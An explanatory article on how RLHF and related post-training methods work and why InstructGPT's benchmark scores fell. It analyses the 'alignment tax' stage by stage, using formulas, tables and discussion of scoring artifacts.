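# Why training on human preferences can lower task performance, and what instruction tuning teaches

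## How language models are trained to follow instructions

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's about 85 percent of the time. But the plain form of RLHF lowered scores on several standard tests of reading comprehension and translation.

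### Predicting text and answering questions

GPT-3 is a base model, which is a language model trained only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) of ordinary text. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Modern base models learn from trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code, and in such text an answer does not always follow a question. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, a base model may respond to one quiz question with another because quiz questions tend to come in lists.

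*Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI's post announcing InstructGPT, attributes GPT-3's failings partly to the mismatch between predicting web text and doing what a user asks. In one sample published with the post, the prompt was "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3 responded with four similar requests, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution.

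None of this shows that GPT-3 lacked the facts. When Ouyang and colleagues asked it what a list in a short program was for, it once produced four multiple-choice options and no answer, but it answered the question in about half of its attempts. OpenAI described the new training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had, and noted that it used less than 2 percent of the computing power and data of the original training. Using so little limits how much the new training can teach the model, but it is weaker evidence that the training can do little damage.

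Before there were instruction-following models, users got answers from base models by few-shot prompting. They put a few worked examples in the prompt, so that the most likely continuation was an answer in the same form. A zero-shot prompt has no examples. Benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, can be run with either kind of prompt. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of openly documented models, uses no examples for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, eight for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and fifteen for PopQA, a set of questions about obscure people and things. The number of examples affects comparisons between a base model and a model trained from it, because a base model can fail a zero-shot test just by answering in the wrong format. Examples are therefore likely to help it more than they help a model that already answers questions.

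### One prompt through the three stages of RLHF

The InstructGPT recipe begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). One of about 40 contractors reads the moon-landing prompt and writes a good answer to it, called a demonstration. The model then learns to imitate the demonstration token by token. With $x$ for the prompt, $y^\star$ for the demonstration and $\pi_\theta$ for the probabilities that the model assigns, training minimises

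$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta\left(y^\star_t \mid x,\, y^\star_{<t}\right)$$

where $y^\star_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y^\star_{<t}$ is everything before it. Suppose the contractor wrote "People went to the moon". Given the prompt and the words "People went to the", training raises the probability of "moon". The formula rewards agreement with this particular answer, and a different explanation that a child would like just as well earns nothing. Note also that the earlier words always come from the contractor, so the model gets no practice at continuing from its own mistakes. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts at this stage. When the demonstrations cover many tasks, each stated as an instruction, researchers call the training instruction tuning.

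Next, the fine-tuned model generates several answers to one prompt, and a rater says which is better. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, illustrates this step with two answers to the moon-landing prompt. One says that the Apollo program culminated in a landing in 1969 and that astronauts collected samples. The other describes a special rocket and two astronauts who walked around and came home safely. A rater with a six-year-old in mind would presumably prefer the second. Both answers are true, so the rater's choice here reflects how well each one suits the reader.

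A reward model turns such choices into numbers. Ouyang and colleagues built theirs from a fine-tuned model by replacing its final layer, so that it takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single score $r_\phi(x,y)$. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, which here is the predicted probability that a rater prefers $y_w$. If the rocket answer scores 2 and the Apollo answer 1, that probability is about 0.73 and the loss about 0.31. With the scores swapped, the loss is about 1.31. The loss therefore falls as the preferred answer's score rises relative to the other's. It depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change it. To get more comparisons from each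 rater, Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank four to nine answers at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

In the last stage the language model generates a new answer to the moon-landing prompt and the reward model scores it. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then adjusts the language model. It makes answers that score better than expected more likely and the others less likely, and it limits the size of each step. The objective is to maximise

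$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the model's own answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model after supervised fine-tuning. The penalty is $\beta$ times the KL divergence, which is the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over answers that the new model generates. For example, if an answer with a score of 2 is about 150 times likelier under the new model than under the reference model, the log ratio is about 5. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, the penalty is 0.5, which reduces the score to 1.5. The formula therefore favors answers that the reward model rates highly and that the reference model could plausibly have generated.

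Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for the penalty in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it learned from, and without the penalty the language model could end up giving only a few high-scoring answers. Neither reason concerns benchmarks, and any protection the penalty gives to translation or reading comprehension is indirect, because the penalty measures how much the model has changed only on the prompts used in training.

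According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts the next token, whereas RLHF works on the whole response and also gives examples of what to avoid. PPO is on-policy because the model trains on answers it has just produced, while training on a contractor's demonstrations is off-policy because the answers come from another source.

### Two later methods

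PPO is expensive, because it needs a separate reward model and a steady supply of fresh answers. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to do without either, which they called direct preference optimization (DPO). The RLHF objective has a known best solution for any given reward, and this lets one rewrite the reward in terms of the language model's own probabilities. Putting the rewritten reward into the reward model's loss gives

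$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(m_w - m_l)\big), \qquad m_i = \log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)$$

Here $m_w$ is the log of the ratio between the preferred answer's probability under the model being trained and its probability under the reference model, and $m_l$ is the same for the rejected answer. The formula rewards the model for favouring the preferred answer over the rejected one more strongly than the reference model did. Each update pushes $m_w$ up and $m_l$ down, most strongly for pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. Standard DPO is off-policy in practice because it uses a fixed collection of pairs. Even if the pairs came from the starting model, they do not change as the model does, and developers often reuse pairs that other models wrote.

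For some prompts, a program can check the answer, so people don't need to judge which answer is better. It can check whether 17 times 24 came out as 408, or whether a piece of code passes its tests. *Tulu 3* named this approach, in which such a check replaces the reward model, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Hybrid-LoRA* (2026) writes the objective as maximising $\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)]$, where $r(x,y)$ might be 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. RLVR uses the same algorithms as RLHF or close variants, and the model again learns from its own answers. Some developers keep the KL penalty, as *Tulu 3* did, and others drop it. RLVR can't be used on the moon-landing prompt, because no program can check whether a six-year-old would understand the answer. On mathematics and code, though, the reward and the benchmark measure nearly the same thing, so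 a rise in those scores after RLVR is much less surprising than a rise after RLHF would be.

### How recent models combine the stages

Post-training is everything that developers do to a model after training it on ordinary text. By 2025, it had expanded beyond the InstructGPT recipe. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a reasoning model trained with supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million examples, then DPO on 200,000 pairs, then reinforcement learning on roughly 100,000 prompts. The rewards in the reinforcement learning stage came from automatic checks and, for open-ended chat, from another language model's judgments. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), which studied the smaller Olmo 3 models, notes that this stage had no KL penalty.

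To improve its reasoning, Olmo 3 was trained on pairs of answers in which the preferred answer came from a large model and the rejected one from a much smaller model of the same family. No human chose between them. This is still usually called "preference training", but we may not learn much about the effects of human preferences from results on such pairs. Lambert remarks that much of what people call human feedback now comes from AI.

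Training recipes in 2026 are even more varied. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) adds on-policy distillation between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, a stage in which the model generates an answer and a larger teacher model supplies target probabilities for each token. This gives the smaller model practice in recovering from its own errors, which demonstrations cannot provide. The reinforcement learning that follows uses both reward models and automatic checks, and includes RLHF. For its V4 models, DeepSeek trained separate experts for different domains with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then merged them by on-policy distillation. The small model in *Limite 1B* (2026) started with distillation and DPO, then alternated between supervised and reinforcement stages. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), even the classic pipeline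 rarely runs just once in commercial use, because developers keep renewing the preference data and the reward models.

This makes the effect of RLHF easier to isolate in older models. With InstructGPT, one can compare the model just before RLHF with the model just after. Comparing a 2026 base model with the finished product combines the effects of half a dozen interventions, some of them designed specifically to raise benchmark scores.

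### What a lower score can mean

OpenAI's 2022 post called the loss an alignment tax: training a model to behave as people want can make it worse at other tasks. The worry was partly about incentives, since developers are less likely to adopt a safety method that makes their models less capable. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) puts a number on the loss. It averages a model's scores over $K$ benchmarks and subtracts the average after preference training from the average before:

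$$F(\pi_\theta) = C(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - C(\pi_\theta), \qquad C(\pi) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} c_k(\pi)$$

Here $c_k(\pi)$ is the score of model $\pi$ on benchmark $k$, and a positive $F$ means a loss. The measure is useful but can hide losses. If the reference model has already been through supervised fine-tuning, $F$ excludes any loss from that stage. Gains can also offset losses, so a model that gains ten points in arithmetic and loses ten in translation can have an $F$ of zero.

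$F$ also doesn't show why the points were lost. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 history questions right before preference training and 60 after. The training may have destroyed the model's ability to answer those ten questions, so that no prompt can recover the answers. Or the model may still be able to answer them, but now hedges or refuses when the questions are asked in their usual form. Or it may have answered all ten correctly in friendly sentences, which the scoring program marked wrong because it accepted only a bare date.

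Scoring errors can be large. *Tulu 3* reports that on MATH, a set of competition problems, models often ignored the required answer format even with examples in the prompt. When the scoring program searched for the answer in three ways instead of one, some scores rose by up to 10 points, with no change to any model. An apparent drop of a few points on such a test could come entirely from the scoring.

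It is harder to tell whether an ability has been destroyed or is only going unused. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends rewording the prompt or adding worked examples, and concludes that the ability was only suppressed if the correct answers return. It also suggests measuring how well the model still predicts ordinary text, and treats a sharp decline as a sign of erasure. These are rules of thumb. Recovery is good evidence that the ability survived, although a long run of examples might reteach a little of the task. If performance does not recover, that shows only that those particular prompts did not work. The guide reserves "alignment tax" for suppressed abilities and "forgetting" for erased ones, but most writers use both terms for any loss of performance, whatever the cause.

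To find out why scores fall, researchers need experiments that change one ingredient at a time, such as the reward, the mix of prompts or the strength of the penalty. These experiments alone would not show whether RLHF lowers scores more than supervised fine-tuning does. InstructGPT was trained with both, so the difference between its scores and GPT-3's cannot be attributed to either method alone. A fair comparison would apply each method to the same starting model with the same prompts. Whether the learned behaviour carries over to unseen tasks is a separate question. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT followed some instructions in French, although more than 96 percent of its training prompts were in English. This suggests transfer, but the model could still have become worse at translating French.

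## The InstructGPT benchmark results of 2022

Ouyang and colleagues published benchmark scores for four versions of GPT-3: the base model, a model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model after plain RLHF (PPO), and a model after RLHF with an addition meant to protect its benchmark scores (PPO-ptx). They named the PPO-ptx version InstructGPT, and raters preferred its answers to GPT-3's about 85 percent of the time. OpenAI noted that its customers used updated models trained with a slightly different method, so the scores describe the research models rather than the exact models customers used.

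The table below shows how the largest models, with 175 billion parameters, scored on seven tests. Three test reading comprehension. In DROP, the model often has to count, sort or subtract to answer a question about a passage. In SQuADv2, about half of the questions can't be answered from the passage, and the model should identify these. In QuAC, the questions are linked, as in a conversation. The other four tests are translation from French to English, HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible continuation of a description), RTE (judging whether a conclusion follows from a passage) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions). Higher scores are better on every test.

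| Test and measure | Prompt | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, F1 | zero-shot | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| | few-shot | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| SQuADv2, F1 | zero-shot | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| | few-shot | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| QuAC, F1 | zero-shot | 42.6 | 45.2 | 34.5 | 41.6 |
| | few-shot | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| French to English, BLEU | zero-shot | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
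| | few-shot | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, % correct | zero-shot | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| | few-shot | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE, % correct | zero-shot | 56.3 | 57.0 | 70.4 | 66.8 |
| | few-shot | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |
| TruthfulQA, % true and informative | instruction | 22.6 | 25.7 | 38.2 | 49.4 |
| | six examples | 25.1 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |

Without examples in the prompt, the PPO model scored 21 points lower than GPT-3 on SQuADv2, 15 lower on translation, 14 lower on DROP and 8 lower on QuAC. On the first three, it also scored lower than the smallest GPT-3 in the study, although it is more than a hundred times larger. That smaller model, which has 1.3 billion parameters, scored 52.0 on SQuADv2, 30.7 on translation and 17.7 on DROP.

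PPO also had large gains. On RTE, where GPT-3 did little better than guessing, PPO got 70 percent right. On TruthfulQA with six examples, it scored three times as high as GPT-3. These gains are big enough to hide the losses in an average. Across the six zero-shot rows and the six-example TruthfulQA row, GPT-3 averages 47.5 and PPO averages 47.9, so the measure $F$, the average score before training minus the average after, would show no loss from RLHF.

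Some of these gains are less solid than they look. RTE has only 277 questions, so PPO's zero-shot gain is 39 more correct answers. That is probably too many to be luck, but a difference of one or two points on this test means very little. The TruthfulQA scores come from language models trained to grade the answers, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that these automatic grades overstated PPO's gains. When people graded the answers, the improvement was "small but significant". Some of the truthfulness also came from giving less informative answers. With a prompt that included the examples and told the model to say "I have no comment" when unsure, 94 percent of PPO's answers counted as true, but only 59 percent as both true and informative.

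Scores for summarising news articles also rose, from 19.6 to 22.7. But for all twelve models, the published scores for summarising Reddit posts are identical to the news scores, so at least one set must be a copying error.

### How the scoring could lower a score

For the reading and translation tests, Ouyang and colleagues generated answers at temperature 0, taking the most probable token at every step, and discarded everything after the first line break. If a model explained its reasoning on one line and gave the result on the next, this removed the result.

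They graded the reading tests by word-overlap F1, a measure that *SQuAD* (2016) introduced for an earlier version of SQuADv2. It ignores punctuation and articles and disregards the order of the words. With $P$ for the share of the answer's words that also occur in the reference answer, and $R$ for the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

One sample question from DROP comes with a passage that lists a city's population by age. The question is "Which age group had the second most people?" and the reference answer is "25 to 44". A model that answers "25 to 44" scores 1. If a model instead answers "The age group with the second most people was 25 to 44", its answer has ten words without the articles, and three of them are in the reference. So $P$ is 0.3, $R$ is 1, and $F_1$ is 0.6 divided by 1.3, or about 0.46, even though the answer is just as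 correct.

The penalty is larger when the reference is a single word. Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019) report that about two-thirds of the answers in *DROP* are numbers. A ten-word sentence containing the right number would score only 0.18. Their version of F1 also gives zero when the numbers don't match, regardless of the other words.

Full-sentence answers are therefore a possible cause of the low scores, but we don't know how many of the lost points they explain. To find out, someone would have to read the models' answers on these tests, which Ouyang and colleagues released, and count the correct ones.

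*Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) reports this kind of count for a later InstructGPT model on 301 factual questions with no passage to read. Without examples, the model's average F1 was 27.5 out of 100, but human checkers judged 71.4 percent of its answers correct. With 64 sample questions and answers in the prompt, F1 rose 23 points to 50.5, while the share judged correct rose only about 4 points to 75.8 percent. An older system called DPR, which copies short phrases from Wikipedia, had a higher F1 of 52.3, but the checkers judged only 58.8 percent of its answers correct.

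*A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) reports a similar result for gpt-3.5-turbo, a chat model that OpenAI released later. On the original SQuAD, where every question has an answer, its F1 was about 55 without examples and 80 with one, and two more examples barely raised it. One example is very unlikely to have taught the model to read, so it presumably showed what an answer should look like. However, neither study compared a model before and after RLHF. A base model can also give rambling answers, which F1 would penalise in the same way.

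The multiple-choice tests allow a rough check because the model doesn't write anything. Software compares the probabilities the model assigns to the given options, so the style of its answers can't affect the score. PPO lost only 3 or 4 points on HellaSwag and gained on RTE, as one would expect if style caused much of the loss elsewhere. But choosing a continuation is also a different skill from finding a fact in a passage or translating a sentence, and RLHF may have harmed it less.

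*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) reports that 5,945 of SQuADv2's 11,873 development questions have no answer in the passage, and that a model gets full marks on these for abstaining and nothing for any other response. A program that always abstained would therefore score 50, more than PPO's 43.7.

The prompt included an instruction to respond "Not in background" when the passage didn't contain the answer. If the scoring compared responses with that phrase, a model that wrote "The passage does not say" would get only 0.29, because the two share only the word "not". But the people who wrote the unanswerable questions also made sure that each passage contained a plausible wrong answer. A model that gave this answer instead of abstaining would have made a real mistake, which is worse for a user than unexpected wording. PPO's average is compatible with either kind of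 failure.

The translation benchmark uses BLEU, which counts the short runs of words that a translation shares with a reference translation. BLEU penalises added comments, but also translations that are correct but free. Fifteen sample translations in the prompt should have discouraged comments, yet PPO still scored 13 points below GPT-3, so comments are unlikely to explain much of the loss. Freer translations might explain more of it, but the scores can't confirm this.

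These problems continued after InstructGPT. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard*, a post about a public ranking of open models, reports that most models scored below 10 out of 100 when the company added DROP to the ranking. The software stopped reading each answer at the first full stop, which cut "12.25" to "12". It also failed to recognise a correct number followed by a line break, and it penalised good models for continuing with a new question after their answer. When Hugging Face cut the answers at the first line break instead, as Ouyang and colleagues had, the DROP scores agreed well with the models' other results. The company still removed DROP from the ranking because a proper correction meant rerunning more than half of the examples.

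According to the RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, the standard practice since about 2024 has been to let post-trained models write freely and have software extract the final answer. This removes the penalty for answering in full sentences, but the extraction can fail. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that the company regraded all 3,751 models in its ranking because its software had been checking mathematical answers badly.

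### At which stage the losses appear

On DROP, with no examples in the prompt, the score fell from 27.5 for GPT-3 to 15.8 after supervised fine-tuning and 13.1 after RLHF, so about four-fifths of the fall came before RLHF. On SQuADv2, the score fell from 64.3 to 57.7 and then to 43.7, so about two-thirds of the fall came with RLHF. For translation, 86 percent of the fall came with RLHF. On QuAC, supervised fine-tuning raised the score by almost 3 points, and RLHF then lowered it by almost 11.

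The SFT model no longer trails GPT-3 on DROP when the prompt includes four sample passages with their questions. It scores 35.9, and GPT-3 scores 35.3. Four samples can't teach a model to count and subtract, so the SFT model must have kept this ability. Without examples, it either didn't use the ability or didn't give the result in the form that the scoring required. The PPO model also improves with examples, but only to 27.8. So when the prompt has examples, the loss on DROP appears only after RLHF.

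Examples in the prompt narrow the gap between PPO and GPT-3 only from 21 points to 18 on SQuADv2, and from 15 to 13 on translation. If the PPO model's only problem had been not knowing the expected format, examples should have helped more. This makes a real loss of ability more likely but doesn't prove it, because RLHF may have given the model a habit of answering in a certain style that was too strong for a few examples to override.

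The smaller drops should be treated with some caution, because GPT-3's score depends on how the test is run. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced it, GPT-3 scored 69.8 on SQuADv2 with examples, the same as in 2022. Its zero-shot score from 2020 was 59.5, as listed in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), while Ouyang and colleagues measured 64.3. The model was presumably the same, so the prompt probably explains the difference of about 5 points. The zero-shot drop on SQuADv2 after supervised fine-tuning was not much larger, at under 7 points.

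The answer also depends on the size of the model. These are the zero-shot SQuADv2 scores for all three sizes:

| Parameters | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 52.0 | 36.9 | 45.4 |
| 6 billion | 58.7 | 46.5 | 47.4 |
| 175 billion | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 |

On SQuADv2, the SFT model has the lowest score at the two smaller sizes, and the PPO model does somewhat better. Results at these sizes suggest that supervised fine-tuning causes the loss, but results at the largest size suggest that RLHF causes most of it. On translation, the PPO model scores lower than the SFT model at every size, and the difference grows from 6 points in the smallest model to 13 in the largest.

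This subtraction is flawed because RLHF didn't start from the SFT model in the table. That model went through the demonstrations 16 times. For RLHF, Ouyang and colleagues used a model that had gone through them only twice, with 10 percent ordinary text from GPT-3's original training data mixed in. They chose this mixture because it helped the later RLHF stage. The table has no scores for this starting model. It had probably moved less far from GPT-3 than the SFT model had, so it may have kept more of GPT-3's benchmark performance. If so, some of the losses that the subtraction assigns to supervised fine-tuning really came with RLHF. The subtraction therefore gives only a rough idea of where the losses arose.

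*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) avoided this flaw. It ran the same kinds of tests on a small open model, OpenLLaMA-3B, and compared the model after RLHF with the instruction-tuned model that RLHF had started from. This comparison doesn't measure losses from supervised fine-tuning, which also occur in newer models. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) tested Qwen3 models, including one with 4 billion parameters, and found that ordinary supervised fine-tuning, without any preference training, caused "a severe alignment tax" on tests of arithmetic, general knowledge and science.

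### Mixing ordinary text into RLHF

Ouyang and colleagues noticed the losses on SQuADv2 and DROP in their early experiments and looked for a remedy. The one they chose was to keep training the model on ordinary text during RLHF. PPO-ptx maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

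The first part is the usual RLHF objective. The new part rewards the model for assigning a high probability to a piece of text $z$ from GPT-3's original training data, as that training did. The coefficient $\gamma$ sets the weight of the new part and is 0 in plain PPO and 27.8 in PPO-ptx.

Each training step combined an adjustment to raise the reward with another, multiplied by $\gamma$, to make sampled ordinary text more probable. The model trained on eight pieces of ordinary text for every answer it wrote during RLHF, which doubled the training time. With four pieces, it often got worse at predicting ordinary text as RLHF went on.

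The remedy worked well when the prompt had examples. On SQuADv2, the few-shot score rose from 52.0 to 69.9, level with GPT-3. DROP came within 2 points of GPT-3 and translation within 3, while HellaSwag ended 3 points above it. Without examples, the results were mixed. Translation recovered about two-thirds of its loss and SQuADv2 about four-fifths, but DROP rose only from 13.1 to 15.2, roughly the SFT model's score. The added text therefore did little to reverse the zero-shot loss on DROP that was already present after supervised fine-tuning.

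PPO-ptx also lost some of RLHF's gains. Its zero-shot score on RTE is 4 points lower than PPO's, and its six-example score on TruthfulQA is 6 points lower. When the TruthfulQA prompt combined the examples with the instruction, the share of true and informative answers fell from 59 percent with PPO to 32 percent with PPO-ptx. With the instruction alone, however, PPO-ptx did better than PPO. Web text contains many popular misconceptions, so training on more of it may have made the model more likely to repeat them. Ouyang and colleagues warn of this kind of side effect.

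They tested how much of the added text was needed by varying $\gamma$ on the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Scores on DROP and SQuADv2 recovered with $\gamma$ at 20 or more. The reward model's scores fell as $\gamma$ rose, but human ratings hardly changed. The recovery seems to apply mainly to prompts with examples. On SQuADv2, the final 1.3-billion-parameter model, trained with $\gamma$ at 27.8, scores 58.3 with examples, compared with 58.9 for GPT-3 at that size. Without examples, it scores 45.5, compared with 52.0 for GPT-3.

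Ouyang and colleagues used DROP and SQuADv2 to choose $\gamma$, so good results on those two tests are partly due to that choice. HellaSwag and translation are a fairer check, and the improvements there suggest that the added text protects performance beyond the tests used for tuning.

A stronger KL penalty would have been a simpler remedy, since it needs no extra data. To test it, Ouyang and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0 and raised $\beta$ in steps from its default of 0.02 to 2.0. In these runs the penalty tied the model to GPT-3, which had not lost performance, instead of to the fine-tuned model. Even at 100 times the default, DROP and SQuADv2 did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. The choice of reference model made little difference. The penalty probably fell short because it applies only to the model's answers to the training prompts, while the added text covers everything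 GPT-3 originally learned from.

In a separate test with the added text in place, raters gave poor marks to models trained with the penalty weight $\beta$ at 0 and at 2, and the best marks to those trained with it at around 0.01 to 0.02. So neither the penalty nor the added text could replace the other, because the penalty helped to keep the answers good while the added text helped to keep the benchmark scores up.

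Both sweeps used only the smallest model. Ouyang and colleagues report that a $\gamma$ of 27.8 worked well at all three sizes, but they did not repeat the KL experiment on the larger ones. Since the SQuADv2 losses arose at different stages in small and large models, the KL penalty might not fail in exactly the same way on larger models.

The added text did not stop the losses permanently. Ouyang and colleagues trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model with PPO-ptx on 512,000 answers instead of the usual 256,000, in three separate runs. On DROP and SQuADv2, the model scored above GPT-3 at the start of training and slightly below it at the end. The scores in the table therefore depend on when training stopped.

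At the start of those runs, the model scored above GPT-3 on both SQuADv2 and DROP, whereas the SFT model of that size in the table scores well below GPT-3 on SQuADv2 and slightly below it on DROP. This is evidence that the SFT model is a poor stand-in for the model that RLHF started from, at least at this size. If the same is true of the largest model, RLHF lowered its scores more than the table suggests, and a brief round of supervised fine-tuning with some ordinary text mixed in may have lowered them very little.

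### Why raters could still prefer InstructGPT

Raters preferred PPO-ptx to GPT-3 85 percent of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 a prompt with examples to help it follow instructions, raters still preferred PPO-ptx 71 percent of the time. On the benchmarks in the table, PPO-ptx is well ahead of GPT-3 on TruthfulQA and RTE, and far behind only on DROP with no examples in the prompt. On the rest, the two are within 5 points. So PPO-ptx, the version OpenAI recommended, is not an extreme case of a model that people like but that fails standard tests.

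Plain PPO is closer to that description. It scored 18 points lower than PPO-ptx on SQuADv2 with examples and 10 points lower on translation, but raters liked the two about equally. Their judgements were not sensitive to what these tests measure.

The prompts explain part of this. Raters judged answers to prompts from OpenAI's customers. About 46 percent of such prompts asked the model to write something, such as a story, and another 11 percent asked for ideas. Only 2.6 percent asked a question about a text supplied with it, as DROP and SQuADv2 do, and translation was too rare to have its own category. A model could get much worse at both tasks without many raters noticing.

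Preferences and benchmarks can even rank two models in opposite orders. Raters preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. With examples in the prompt, InstructGPT scores 56 percent on HellaSwag and 28 on translation, while GPT-3 scores 79 percent and 40. GPT-3 has more knowledge and better reading ability by any of these tests, but a customer who typed in a request was more likely to get a useful reply from InstructGPT.

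One of the raters' findings concerns reading, and it suggests the opposite of the SQuADv2 result. On customers' prompts where the answer should use only the text provided, such as summaries and questions about a passage, InstructGPT models made things up 21 percent of the time and GPT-3 models 41 percent. These figures combine all three model sizes, and making things up is only one way to fail at reading. Still, a model that had become much worse at using a passage would be unlikely to make things up about half as often. The reading benchmarks, which used zero-shot prompts and scored answers by word overlap, may therefore exaggerate how much reading ability InstructGPT lost.

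## Results reported for later models, stage by stage

Developers of later large models have reported much smaller losses from preference training than InstructGPT's, mostly 1 to 4 points, along with many gains. But few repeated the tests on which InstructGPT did worst, so their results are better evidence about mathematics, coding and exam questions than about translation or short answers to reading questions.

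### Anthropic's models in 2022

A month after the InstructGPT paper, the AI company Anthropic published nearly the opposite result. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues applied RLHF to models of several sizes, up to 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers talked with a model and at each turn chose the more helpful of two responses. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and marked the more harmful response. RLHF lowered the small models' average score on seven tests of knowledge and common sense. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored higher after RLHF when the prompt had no examples, and about the same when it had some. Bai and colleagues concluded that the answer to whether RLHF harms large models' capabilities "seems to be an almost-categorical no".

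If RLHF helps only when the prompt has no examples, it probably does much the same job as examples. The programming results fit this explanation. Bai and colleagues took models with extra training in Python and gave them RLHF on ordinary conversations, which contained hardly any code. They then tested the models on HumanEval, in which a model completes a function from its description and software runs the result. RLHF again made the small models worse and the large ones better. But a large model without RLHF did slightly better than one with it when the prompt for the model without RLHF included a couple of code examples.

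The effect of size is puzzling, because plain RLHF lowered InstructGPT's zero-shot SQuADv2 scores more in larger models. The choice of tests may explain part of the difference between the InstructGPT and Anthropic results. Five of Anthropic's seven tests are multiple-choice, a format in which InstructGPT lost little. Anthropic's large models improved on every test except TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself. Anthropic's training also differed, in that it had no supervised stage on written demonstrations and the crowdworkers had mostly rated answers from 52-billion-parameter models. Bai and colleagues suggest that these ratings may have favoured the large models, since they covered answers like those the large models gave.

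They also warn that studying alignment only in small models could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones. The warning applies to much of the later experimental work, including the OpenLLaMA-3B test described earlier, because researchers outside the big companies can rarely afford to train larger models.

### The GPT-3.5 series

OpenAI's next models seemed to let outsiders directly compare supervised training with RLHF. OpenAI made text-davinci-002 by fine-tuning the series' base model, code-davinci-002, on human-written demonstrations and on answers from its own models that raters had scored 7 out of 7. It then released text-davinci-003, which it had trained with PPO and a reward model.

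*A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* compares these models on nine kinds of language task. In one test, models judge whether a laptop review is positive or negative about a particular feature. Without examples in the prompt, the base model got 93 percent right, text-davinci-002 86 percent and text-davinci-003 84 percent. With three examples, the figures were 97, 85 and 86 percent. So most of the drop without examples, and all of the drop with them, occurred before PPO.

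The study tested reading comprehension with SQuADv2 and the original SQuAD and found a similar pattern. The base model did best without examples, and the two later models performed about equally well. In InstructGPT, by contrast, about two-thirds of the fall on SQuADv2 came with RLHF. Overall, the study found text-davinci-003 comparable to text-davinci-002 on most tasks, but worse at classifying sentiment and at semantic matching (judging whether two sentences mean the same thing).

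This comparison does not isolate the effect of RLHF. The supervised model had already learned from human ratings, because raters had picked some of the answers it imitated, so the comparison is between two ways of using human preferences. OpenAI also trained each model on the best data it had at the time, so the later model may have learned from different data as well as by a different method.

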